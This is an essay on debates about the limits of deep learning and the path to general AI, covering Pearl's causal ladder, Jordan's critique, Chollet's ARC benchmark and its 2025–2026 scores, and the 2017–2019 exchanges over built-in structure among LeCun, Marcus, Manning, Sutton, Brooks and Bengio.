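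### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions into three levels. Questions of association ask what one observation tells us about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its sales records. Questions of intervention ask what will happen if somebody acts, such as when the shop doubles a price. The shop can't answer this from old records alone, because customers may react differently to the new price than they did when the price was high for some other reason. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl's central claim is that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from lower levels.

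An invented example shows why. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, normal blood pressure | 80 | 60 |
| Drug, high blood pressure | 20 | 5 |
| No drug, normal blood pressure | 20 | 15 |
| No drug, high blood pressure | 80 | 20 |

Of the 100 patients who took the drug, 65 recovered, compared with 35 of the 100 who did not. A program trained on these records would correctly predict that a patient taking the drug has a 65% chance of recovery. But the hospital wants to know whether to give the drug to everyone, and the records fit two explanations that lead to different answers.

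In one story, nurses measure blood pressure before treatment, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients whose pressure is normal. The drug does nothing. With or without it, 75% of patients with normal pressure recover, as do 25% of those with high pressure. Half of the 200 patients have normal pressure, so if everyone took the drug, ½ × 75% + ½ × 25% = 50% would recover, the same as now. Pearl writes this calculation as P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), which weights the recovery rate in each blood pressure group by that group's share of all the patients.

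In the other story, nurses measured blood pressure after treatment. The drug lowers blood pressure, which helps people recover. Assuming the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the recovery rate would be 65% if everyone took the drug and 35% if no one did.

Both stories fit every number in the table, and a million more records of the same kind would only make the percentages more exact. Choosing between the stories requires knowing when the nurses took their measurements, or running an experiment that assigns the drug by coin toss. Pearl's method is to draw such knowledge as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and then use the diagram to work out which calculation to do.

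Even an experiment leaves the counterfactual question open. Suppose a trial confirms that 65% of patients recover with the drug and 35% without it. In every 100 people, the drug might cure 30 who would have stayed ill and harm nobody, or it might cure 65 and prevent the other 35 from recovering. The trial would give the same result either way, so it cannot show whether a patient who recovered did so because of the drug.

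### Whether the barrier applies to deep learning

Pearl thought deep learning lacked causal models. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting", and that the need for causal models was "a mathematical fact, not opinion". But he also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. In a newspaper essay that May, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine learning programs couldn't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way round.

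Pearl gave no date for human-level AI, but he never suggested it was impossible, and in Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* he called causal reasoning "the route" to it. He told the interviewer that in maybe ten years people would program models of reality into machines, and that later the machines would propose and test models of their own. He also expected robots with free will, and thought people would know that a robot could do evil when it consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain social norms. He was sure that deep learning could not reach general AI by itself, but he thought dangerous machines were possible.

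Few experts dispute Pearl's mathematics, but they disagree about which systems learn only from observed data. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), a tutorial prompted by his interview, calls the phrase "curve fitting" an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning. AlphaGo made moves and received the results, so within the game it had the kind of information that Pearl's second level requires. A defender of Pearl can correctly reply that the experiments supply the causal knowledge and the network only fits curves to their results. But a system that both runs the experiments and fits the curves can still gain causal knowledge.

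Text is another exception, which Pearl did not discuss. A language model learns only by observing, but the text it observes includes the results of interventions, such as drug trials and increases in cigarette taxes. It also includes explanations of cause and effect, for example that roosters do not make the sun rise. Pearl's argument shows that a machine cannot work out the drug's effect from the hospital's table alone, but a machine could also use a nurse's note about when she measured blood pressure.

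This is probably why his examples have dated. In 2018 he wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes." Today's chatbots can discuss smuggling, withdrawal and lost tax revenue, and they can do the hospital calculation if somebody tells them which story is true. But, as with Marcus's example of height and vocabulary, a correct answer may only repeat the training text. An invented disease with an unfamiliar mechanism is a better test than a rooster, because nobody has written down the answer.

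Pearl also warned that a machine trained in one environment can't be expected to work well in another unless somebody knows what has changed. This point has lasted better. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), by machine learning researchers, also argues that causal models matter for robustness and for handling situations unlike the training data. However capable its software is, a shop that wants to know the effect of a higher price still has to try it or make assumptions about its customers.

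Pearl's forecast of how machines would learn about cause and effect looks mostly wrong. He expected people to program models of reality into machines first, but language models acquired much of their causal knowledge from ordinary writing. Some can now also run small experiments. An AI agent that changes one line of a program, runs it and checks the result is intervening, which Pearl said learning machines would have to be able to do.

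### Jordan's case against imitation

On 19 April 2018, Jordan posted an essay, "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", on Medium. Language Log cited it alongside Marcus's paper as a challenge to the belief that deep learning would solve every problem. LeCun had criticised Marcus for not developing algorithms himself, but Jordan was harder to dismiss because he was one of the most influential researchers in machine learning.

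Jordan opened with a story about his own family. A scan of his unborn child showed white spots around the heart. A geneticist took them as a sign of Down syndrome and raised the possibility of a test that carried some risk to the baby. Jordan looked up the statistics behind the diagnosis and found that they came from an older machine with lower resolution. He concluded that the spots on the new machine's scan were probably noise. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter, but other parents must have received the same diagnosis, and some would have accepted the risk.

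The people in this story needed a system that tracked where its data came from and detected when a number from one hospital's equipment no longer applied to another's, not a machine that thinks like a person. Jordan compared the state of such work to bridge-building before civil engineering, when people relied on intuition and some bridges fell down.

According to Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (2018), Jordan thought people used the term "AI" for three different aims. Human-imitative AI tries to reproduce human intelligence. Intelligence augmentation builds tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines. Intelligent infrastructure connects computers, data and physical equipment into systems that support medicine, transport or trade. He wanted researchers to work on the second and third aims directly, rather than hope that a human-like machine would achieve them.

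Jordan argued that human-like AI was very far off. Researchers had not yet given language programs a grasp of meaning, and they did not know how to build machines that infer causes, represent uncertainty well or pursue long-term goals. He also argued that human-like AI would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two aims, augmenting human intelligence and building intelligent infrastructure. People are not especially good at the work that large systems require. A network of driverless cars, for example, might look more like air traffic control than like a million artificial drivers each watching the road.

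When a journal republished the essay in 2019, it added eleven comments, which Conversable Economist lists in *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019). Rodney Brooks wrote one, and Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote another. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), Grosz agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems work as their makers claim. She also thought Jordan had shown how many people had lost sight of the richness of human intelligence.

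Jordan's "very far" can't be graded as right or wrong. His list of unsolved problems is more useful because progress on it has been so uneven. Language models are much better at using language in context, and they can at least discuss causes sensibly, but they are still often overconfident. AI agents now pursue goals over hours, which would have been hard to imagine in 2018, but people do not yet trust them to work unsupervised for months.

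Jordan was less right about the value of imitation. Language models learn to continue text as a person would, which is a very literal form of imitation. Yet people use them mainly as tools for writing, programming and looking things up, which is the augmentation he wanted. Imitating people turned out to be a good way to achieve it, at least for work done in words, because so much human skill was already written down.

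Jordan's worry about whole systems has held up better. When Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets during the power cut, better driving software would have sent fewer requests for help. But the failure was in how the cars and the staff worked together, which is a problem of infrastructure in his sense.

### What Chollet wrote in 2017

Chollet had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, so he was criticising a method he had helped thousands of people to use. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras blog in July 2017, he distinguished "local generalization", coping with cases close to the training data, from "extreme generalization", adapting to something radically new from very little data. He argued that a network would need an enormous number of launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics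 and get there in a few attempts.

Chollet thought more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate" such problems. That December he tweeted that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his paper.

Unlike many critics, Chollet described what he thought would work. In *The future of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog, he predicted that models would become more like computer programs. They would use neural networks for intuition and pattern recognition, and loops, variables and search for reasoning. A search process would assemble these models from a library of reusable parts, and he was willing to call the result a general AI. He thought backpropagation could not be the main way to train such systems.

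In the same post he dismissed the "robot apocalypse" as "pure fantasy". He gave his reasons later that year in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", an essay against the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would quickly become vastly more intelligent. In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He also argued that what people can achieve depends less on their brains than on their surroundings and on the tools and knowledge their civilisation has stored up.

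Chollet was right that surroundings matter. Even a brilliant machine has to wait for patients to respond when it tests a drug. But he also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "profoundly annoyed" by this, since the theorem concerns random problems. Real-world problems are not random. If the theorem ruled out a machine far more capable than people, it would also rule out people being far more capable than chimpanzees.

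MIRI, the institute Muehlhauser once headed, made the same comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence confers almost supernatural power over the environment, and MIRI replied that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". It added that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so even a sound argument against self-improvement would not rule out sudden progress.

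### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Two years later, Chollet made a more lasting contribution in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Like Brooks, he warned against inferring intelligence from a machine's skill at a task. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a chess program's makers may have built in the skill or trained the program on millions of practice games.

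He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A comparison of two systems must account for what each knew at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from those it had practised. If two people with similar backgrounds learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after three rounds and the other after three hundred, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition, even though they end up equally good.

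The definition makes general AI a matter of degree. Chollet thought it unsound to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People solve small puzzles about routes on a flat map almost perfectly but do very badly in four dimensions. He also wrote that there was no reason to assume human efficiency is an upper limit, and that people might build systems that surpass it. The tone is quite different from that of his essay on the intelligence explosion.

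### A puzzle from ARC

Chollet tried to turn his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It has 1,000 hand-made puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simplified version of one of his puzzles, cut down to a single row, where R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty one:

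```
Example 1:   R . . . B .     becomes    . . . R B .
Example 2:   . B . . R .     becomes    . B R . . .
Test:        R R . . . . B   becomes    ?
```

From the first example alone, the rule could be "move red three squares to the right". The second example rules that out, because red moves two squares to the left. In both, red moves towards blue until they touch. The test row has two red squares, which most people immediately see as a single object and slide along intact, giving `. . . . R R B`.

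The puzzles use no words or pictures of familiar things. Chollet wanted them to require only knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as that adjacent squares can form an object, that things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted, and that shapes can be rotated or reflected. Guessing won't work, because a typical grid of 9 by 10 squares in ten colours can be filled in 10⁹⁰ ways and the solver gets three tries.

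In 2019 Chollet wrote that people could solve most of the ARC puzzles without practice and that no existing machine learning technique could make a meaningful attempt. His evidence about people was thin, because he had checked only that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle. He suggested that a solver might search through short programs until it found one that turned every input grid into its output grid. He thought a machine that matched people on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations.

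Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and noted that nobody had shown that a good ARC score predicts anything else. He also warned that the puzzles might overlap enough for a program to solve many by an unintelligent shortcut. He planned public contests partly to find such shortcuts. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the first, which ran for three months on the competition site Kaggle in 2020.

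### The scores

For about five years, making language models far larger transformed the rest of the field, but the models still did badly on ARC's puzzles, which many people find easy. This supported Chollet's prediction that more layers and data would not be enough. The breakthrough came when companies trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, trying out ideas and discarding them. Models that answer without this step still did poorly on the original ARC in March 2026.

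Chollet was partly right here. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes his earlier comment that language models could not adapt to novelty unless somebody used them in a search loop or something similar, and reasoning at length resembles such a loop. He was less accurate about how these systems would work. Reasoning models remain large neural networks trained by backpropagation, and they reason mostly in ordinary language, not in programs assembled from a library.

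The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the contest and the test, now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and has added a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore small interactive games without instructions. In 2019, Chollet had already wished for an interactive test, because people usually solve problems by trying things and seeing what happens.

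| System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 45% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | about 8% |
| SOAR, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | up to 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% |
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

The 2025 results come from ARC Prize, which gave both systems a paper award. The Tiny Recursive Model is the most revealing entry because it has only about 7 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and can only solve puzzles. If such a system can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, that score does not show the broad, human-like ability that Chollet hoped a full solver would have, and the benchmark probably allowed the shortcuts he worried about.

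A score of 98% is more impressive, especially from a model that can also write programs and answer questions, but it still doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. ARC limits how many examples a solver gets for each puzzle, but nobody can limit what a company's model has practised on beforehand. Most of the original puzzles have been public since 2019, and companies can generate as many similar ones as they like. Chollet wrote in his paper that a good test should make it impossible to reach a high score through unlimited training data, and ARC-AGI-1 no longer meets that condition.

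The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the new test came out. People can complete all of its games. Six months later, the best model had passed 60%, so the launch scores did not prove that machines could not cope with novelty.

Astra's score also depended heavily on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7% with its standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI says its model "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison and says it is not claiming that Astra is general AI.

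Both figures are useful. If the extra features help with any long task, OpenAI can reasonably count them as part of its system, just as a person can take notes during a test without losing marks. But comparing models requires the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and marks unfinished tasks as wrong, so that a company can't reach the top just by spending more.

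Chollet has continued to argue that language models alone will not become general AI. He left Google after nine years to start his own AI company. In a talk summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he said that much of the models' apparent progress came from human annotators patching one weakness at a time. That may be true of some tests, but it is a poor explanation of progress on ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation designs the games so that nobody can patch a model for them in advance.

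## Public debates over built-in structure and learning, 2017 to 2019

Chollet built his puzzles around knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. A machine's makers can build in such knowledge, or they can give the machine a general learning method and enough data to acquire it. Five public exchanges between October 2017 and December 2019 were about which approach would lead to general AI. Gary Marcus took part in three of them.

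### What convolution builds in

Every learning system has some built-in structure. Before training a neural network, engineers choose how many layers it has, what its inputs and outputs represent, and how fast its weights change. The dispute was over how much more structure a network needs. Convolution, used in most image networks of the time, is the clearest example of added structure.

Suppose a row of five pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, is 0 0 1 1 1. A simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so it has a weight of −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. Sliding the detector along the row gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which puts the edge at the second position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 1 and the detector gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so the same two weights find the edge in its new place.

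An ordinary layer would connect each of the four outputs to all five pixels, so training would have to set 20 weights. If no training picture had an edge at the third position, the third output would never learn to find one there. The difference in the number of weights grows quickly with the size of the picture. For a black-and-white photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ordinary layer with one output per pixel needs about 2.5 billion weights, while a three-by-three convolution needs nine.

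An engineer who uses convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This is nearly always true of cats in photographs but not quite true on a chessboard, where a pawn can move two squares from its starting row but only one from anywhere else. Building in an assumption can save a great deal of data and computing if it is correct, but it gets in the way of learning if it is wrong.

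### LeCun and Marcus in New York

On 5 October 2017, Yann LeCun and Marcus debated at New York University, where both were professors. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness summarized their positions in its event notice, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most. Marcus held that such systems would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular kinds of problem. The hosts compared this to the old dispute in psychology between nativists and empiricists over how much of the mind is there from birth.

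In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treats thinking as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. At the debate, he proposed ten things that AI would probably need from the start, including ways of representing objects, operations over variables, causality, and cost-benefit analysis. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate.

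One of the ten was translational invariance, which convolution builds in, so LeCun was saying that general AI could do without his own most famous contribution. In 1989 he had justified convolution by arguing that a network generalises better "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up", a sentence that Marcus quotes against him. The two positions are compatible, because a built-in assumption could be very useful in 1989, when data sets were small and computers were slow, without always being necessary.

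Marcus's strongest evidence came from babies and animals. Infants can keep track of objects early in life, and newborn chicks seem to recognise faces. His own team found that seven-month-old babies could pick up abstract rules after hearing an artificial language for two minutes. These studies make a blank slate a very poor description of the human mind, but they don't show that a machine must start the same way. Marcus gives one reason animals have so much built in, which is that a baby ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn by falling. A program in a simulator doesn't face that danger and can learn from a million falls.

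The evening was friendly. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that LeCun used to call him his favourite critic. Three months after that evening, they were quarrelling on Twitter over Marcus's paper on deep learning.

### What AlphaZero had at the start

The best evidence for the learning side came from DeepMind. Two weeks after the New York debate, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had become stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo without studying any human games. The team wrote that the program had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. In December DeepMind extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with a program named AlphaZero.

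Marcus's January 2018 paper mostly lists what DeepMind's programmers built into its game-playing programs before training. They supplied the rules and the layout of the board. They used convolution, which suits Go because many patterns of stones have much the same value anywhere except near the edge. They also wrote the tree search, which tries out moves, the opponent's replies and its own responses, and keeps statistics on which first moves turn out well.

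The team also used the symmetry of the Go board in AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so a position can have eight equivalent versions. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. Marcus points out that a person at DeepMind chose to leave this feature out when the program learned chess.

Marcus was right that the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of DeepMind's article claimed too much. But AlphaGo Zero beat by a large margin its predecessors that had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. DeepMind kept the search and convolution but removed human knowledge of how to play Go, and the program improved. Marcus regarded the program as a hybrid close to what he had been recommending, since tree search is a classic symbolic technique.

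DeepMind's earlier Atari program had been much closer to a blank slate, with no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspected, without evidence, that the company had tried it on Go, failed, and not reported the failure. He admitted that his criticism of DeepMind's claims was better supported than his own claim that the right innate machinery would help with many kinds of problems, because nobody had systematically searched for the kinds of machinery that help most.

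Marcus had expected that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either program had. DeepMind soon tested part of this argument with MuZero, which it described in November 2019. MuZero learned for itself how moves change a game. It was told which moves were legal in the current position, but had to plan ahead without the rules. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and did better than earlier programs on the Atari games. The rules therefore did not have to be built in, but the tree search still was, as Marcus would have predicted.

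### A necessary evil

LeCun argued his case more fully at Stanford on 2 February 2018, in a discussion with Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist who wanted more linguistic structure in neural networks. The moderator, See (2018), reports in *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* that the two agreed more than the audience had expected. Both thought some structure was necessary, but Manning called it a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil".

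LeCun objected that every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date. He gave the example of the brain, which has no convolution because nothing forces nerve cells in different places to share connection strengths. Yet it learns edge detectors much like those in a convolutional network just by looking at the world. He argued that once machines could learn this well without labels, engineers would not need to design the structure. He said that a network without such constraints would work just as well but would take longer to train.

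That last concession matters because training 2.5 billion weights where nine would do could take too long to be feasible, which would make the structure necessary in practice, even if not in principle. No single experiment could disprove LeCun's claim either, since he could always say that the unstructured network needed more time.

Manning argued that because a clause in a sentence can contain another clause, a network should have this nesting built into its design, which would let it learn from less data and at a more abstract level. He conceded that networks designed as trees had produced mixed results. He also discussed *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, in which a network with no built-in trees learned to turn sentences into grammatical trees. That result favours LeCun.

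Manning was most forceful about the effect of big data on research. He said that with enough data and computing power, a team could succeed with "glorified nearest neighbor learning", in which a system answers a new question by finding similar old ones. He thought this had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics because it removed the incentive to build systems that learn efficiently. See could not get LeCun to say clearly whether he agreed, though LeCun accepted that deep learning lacked basic principles.

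Near the end of his debate with Manning, LeCun claimed that language was "not that complicated" and not crucial to general intelligence. foldl.me's *LeCun* quotes him calling it "sort of an epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product of intelligence. His evidence was that orangutans are nearly as intelligent as people and have no language. Manning replied that language allows everyone to share in one person's intelligence.

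Large language models reflect ideas from both men. LeCun wanted machines to learn by predicting "everything from everything", and language models do something close to this. But they learn from language, which he had played down, and they are useful largely for the reason Manning gave. Researchers adopted the transformer, which has no built-in grammar, instead of the tree-shaped networks Manning had hoped for, though his complaint about inefficiency still applies.

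### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

On 13 March 2019, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that people in the field still cite often. Sutton argues that across 70 years, the methods that make the most of computing power have beaten those that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, and on that assumption adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. If built-in knowledge cuts the computing a program needs by a factor of ten, falling prices would provide the same gain in less than seven years. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge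 can also do lasting harm, because it complicates the program in ways that make it harder to use the extra power.

Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that can find knowledge, and that search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit.

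Sutton's vision example fits the lesson less well than his others. He writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But convolution builds in human knowledge about images, and later in the essay he lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. By his own argument, a more general method should eventually replace convolution too.

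Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). His first objection concerned convolution, which builds into a network the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought it would be "pedantic to the extreme" to make a network learn this, and that doing so would multiply the computation needed for training many times over. He then gave an example of an ability that had not been built in. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light because the brain corrects for lighting. One network for self-driving cars had no such correction and mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which is white.

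Brooks also argued that these systems still relied on human knowledge, only in a different place. People still choose the design of the network and label the training pictures, and he called it "sleight of hand" to say that the machine had done without them. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarises this as a denial that any of the celebrated successes were cases of pure search and learning. Brooks's point is a good correction to the way people talked about these systems, but it weakens Sutton's argument less, because Sutton could restate it as a claim that human effort achieves more when people put it into general methods.

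Brooks also wrote that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip, was slowing down. He said the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that training the largest networks was already beyond a university department's budget. One reader answered that a person takes about 10,000 hours to master a skill and a machine may take only days, so the total energy might be similar. At those wattages, the totals would be equal if the machine took 80 hours. Brooks replied that 10,000 hours is what it takes to become an expert, while children learn many concepts in seconds.

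Brooks was right that this kind of research would move to a few rich companies, but wrong that the cost would prevent much further progress, because the companies bought far more chips instead of waiting for better ones. His worry that every new problem would need its own specialised chip has also faded, since the transformer works for text, images and sound.

Another reader of Brooks's post thought both men were right. The trick, this reader said, is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones, and it is often unclear how to do that. Brooks still held his opinion in January 2021, when he called learning everything from scratch a "fetish" and told a story about his 18-month-old grandson. Faced with a locked door, the boy tried all sorts of movements on the lock and didn't push at random on the wood. Brooks estimated that knowing where to direct attention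 made the problem a hundred or so times smaller than it would be for a program that had to learn everything.

### Marcus's answer to Sutton

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, accepted Sutton's examples but pointed out that they all came from closed problems, such as games and labelling objects, whereas common sense is open-ended. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, for example, the astronauts and engineers had to improvise an air filter from what was on board, a task no program could have practised a million times.

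He had made the same point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Toward a Hybrid of Deep Learning and Symbolic AI*, where he called reading "completely outside the current technology". A Go board has only 361 places to put a stone, he said, but the next sentence in a book could be anything. Lex Fridman, the host, suggested that language was still much more constrained than the physical world and so closer to Go than Marcus thought. (Marcus mentioned in the interview that he had recently founded a company with Brooks, so the two were business partners as well as allies.)

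Marcus used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as evidence. He gave it the start of a sentence about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, and it continued with "seventeen" instead of seven. When he gave it a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not collected, it gave their location as "my mom's house". Marcus thought systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reasoned over detailed internal models of the world.

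Current chatbots answer both questions correctly, along with far harder ones, and Fridman's guess looks better than Marcus's because language models have advanced much further than household robots. But Marcus had not said that people must write the internal models by hand, so a defender can suggest that newer networks have learned such models from text. If so, he was right that a reliable system needs internal models but overestimated how much of them engineers would have to supply.

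### Bengio and Marcus in Montreal

The last exchange took place on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio directed. The organiser, Montreal.AI, gives its title as "The Best Way Forward for AI" on its *Debate* page. In Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether "big data and deep learning alone" were enough for general AI. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), a viewer, gigasquid, summarised Bengio as saying that deep learning could reach general AI by its own methods, and Marcus as saying that it needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines.

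Bengio himself saw weaknesses in the networks of 2019. Twelve days earlier he had given a talk, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", whose title borrowed psychologists' labels for quick intuition and slow, deliberate thought. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, he wanted new networks that could combine familiar parts in new ways, handle data unlike their training examples, and learn about causes. Marcus quotes him as writing that current methods "seem weak" outside the range of their training data.

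This was very close to Marcus's diagnosis, and it made Bengio a more difficult opponent than LeCun had been. If deep learning researchers could see the weaknesses of existing networks and had plans for fixing them, those weaknesses were no argument against the method. Bengio's group was working on networks that could learn separate modules and causal relationships from data. Marcus wrote two months later that he was "quite sympathetic" to both projects but that "stronger medicine may be needed". He gave no result that would show whether he or Bengio was right.

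Smith (2020, *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*) reports that Bengio and Marcus found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed about terminology and history. The argument over terminology continued after the debate. Marcus published a critique on 26 December, subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio answered the same day. The next day Marcus replied again and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning. On New Year's Day Marcus published another piece, with "terminology" in the title.

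### Disagreements about words

Everyone in these exchanges thought the AI of the day was missing something. In a November 2018 tweet recorded in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), LeCun wrote that since deep learning existed and general AI did not, it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something". He added that deep learning, which he defined as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be part of the solution, and Marcus agreed. The speakers disagreed about what to add, but part of the dispute came from three words that they used in different ways.

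Part of the debate was over the meaning of "innate." Marcus used it for whatever a system acquires without learning, but he noted a review that had found more than two dozen uses of the term. Some of his critics said that evolution is itself a form of learning, which would make almost nothing innate. He replied that under such a loose definition, rock formations would count as learning too. At Stanford, LeCun and Manning disagreed about whether the layers of a convolutional network, which build larger patterns out of smaller ones, were structure that engineers had put in or that the network had learned.

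The meaning of "deep learning" was also disputed. LeCun's definition covers any system whose parts all learn by small adjustments to weights, so it is as loose as the one Dietterich had used against Marcus. In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus complains that Bengio required only that deep learning be "neurologically based", while other researchers in the field had told him the opposite.

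Marcus's word "symbol" caused as much confusion. His *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* explains symbol manipulation as a set of processes that treat thinking as a kind of algebra. He meant that a system's internal steps should work on variables, but words are also symbols in the ordinary sense, and networks had been reading and writing them for years. His opponents could agree that machines need to do algebra while denying that anybody has to build that ability in.

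In October 2019, OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, and *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes the argument that followed. The network had learned to turn the cube with five fingers, which was the hard part, but the list of turns came from Kociemba's algorithm, an ordinary program. Marcus pointed out that the network had not worked out the solution. Others replied that it could have learned to do so with more training. Both statements are probably true, and the two sides argued even though they agreed on what the robot did.

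### What later systems have tested

Some of the disagreement could be tested, because engineers can remove a built-in part and see whether the system still works. In 2020 researchers at Google tested convolution this way by cutting photographs into small squares and feeding them to a transformer, as if the squares were words in a sentence. Trained on the roughly 1.2 million pictures of the ImageNet challenge, the transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. Trained on 300 million pictures, it did as well or better, having mostly learned from data what convolution builds in.

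This is good evidence for LeCun and Sutton, though the network needed a few hundred million pictures. Needing that much data supports Manning and Brooks too, who had said that structure lets a system learn from less. Google's team also kept a little of the old assumption, since the network applies the same weights to every square.

Language models are the largest test of the bitter lesson, and most people count them as a victory for it. They use a general method, contain no grammar or dictionary of common sense, and improved enormously with more data and computing. They got this far without Manning's trees or the ten innate elements that Marcus proposed. But Sutton also wrote that he wanted machines that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". Nobody wrote rules into language models by hand, which is what Sutton warned against, but they start from a vast record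 of what people have discovered and are still a long way from a machine that learns about the world by trying things.

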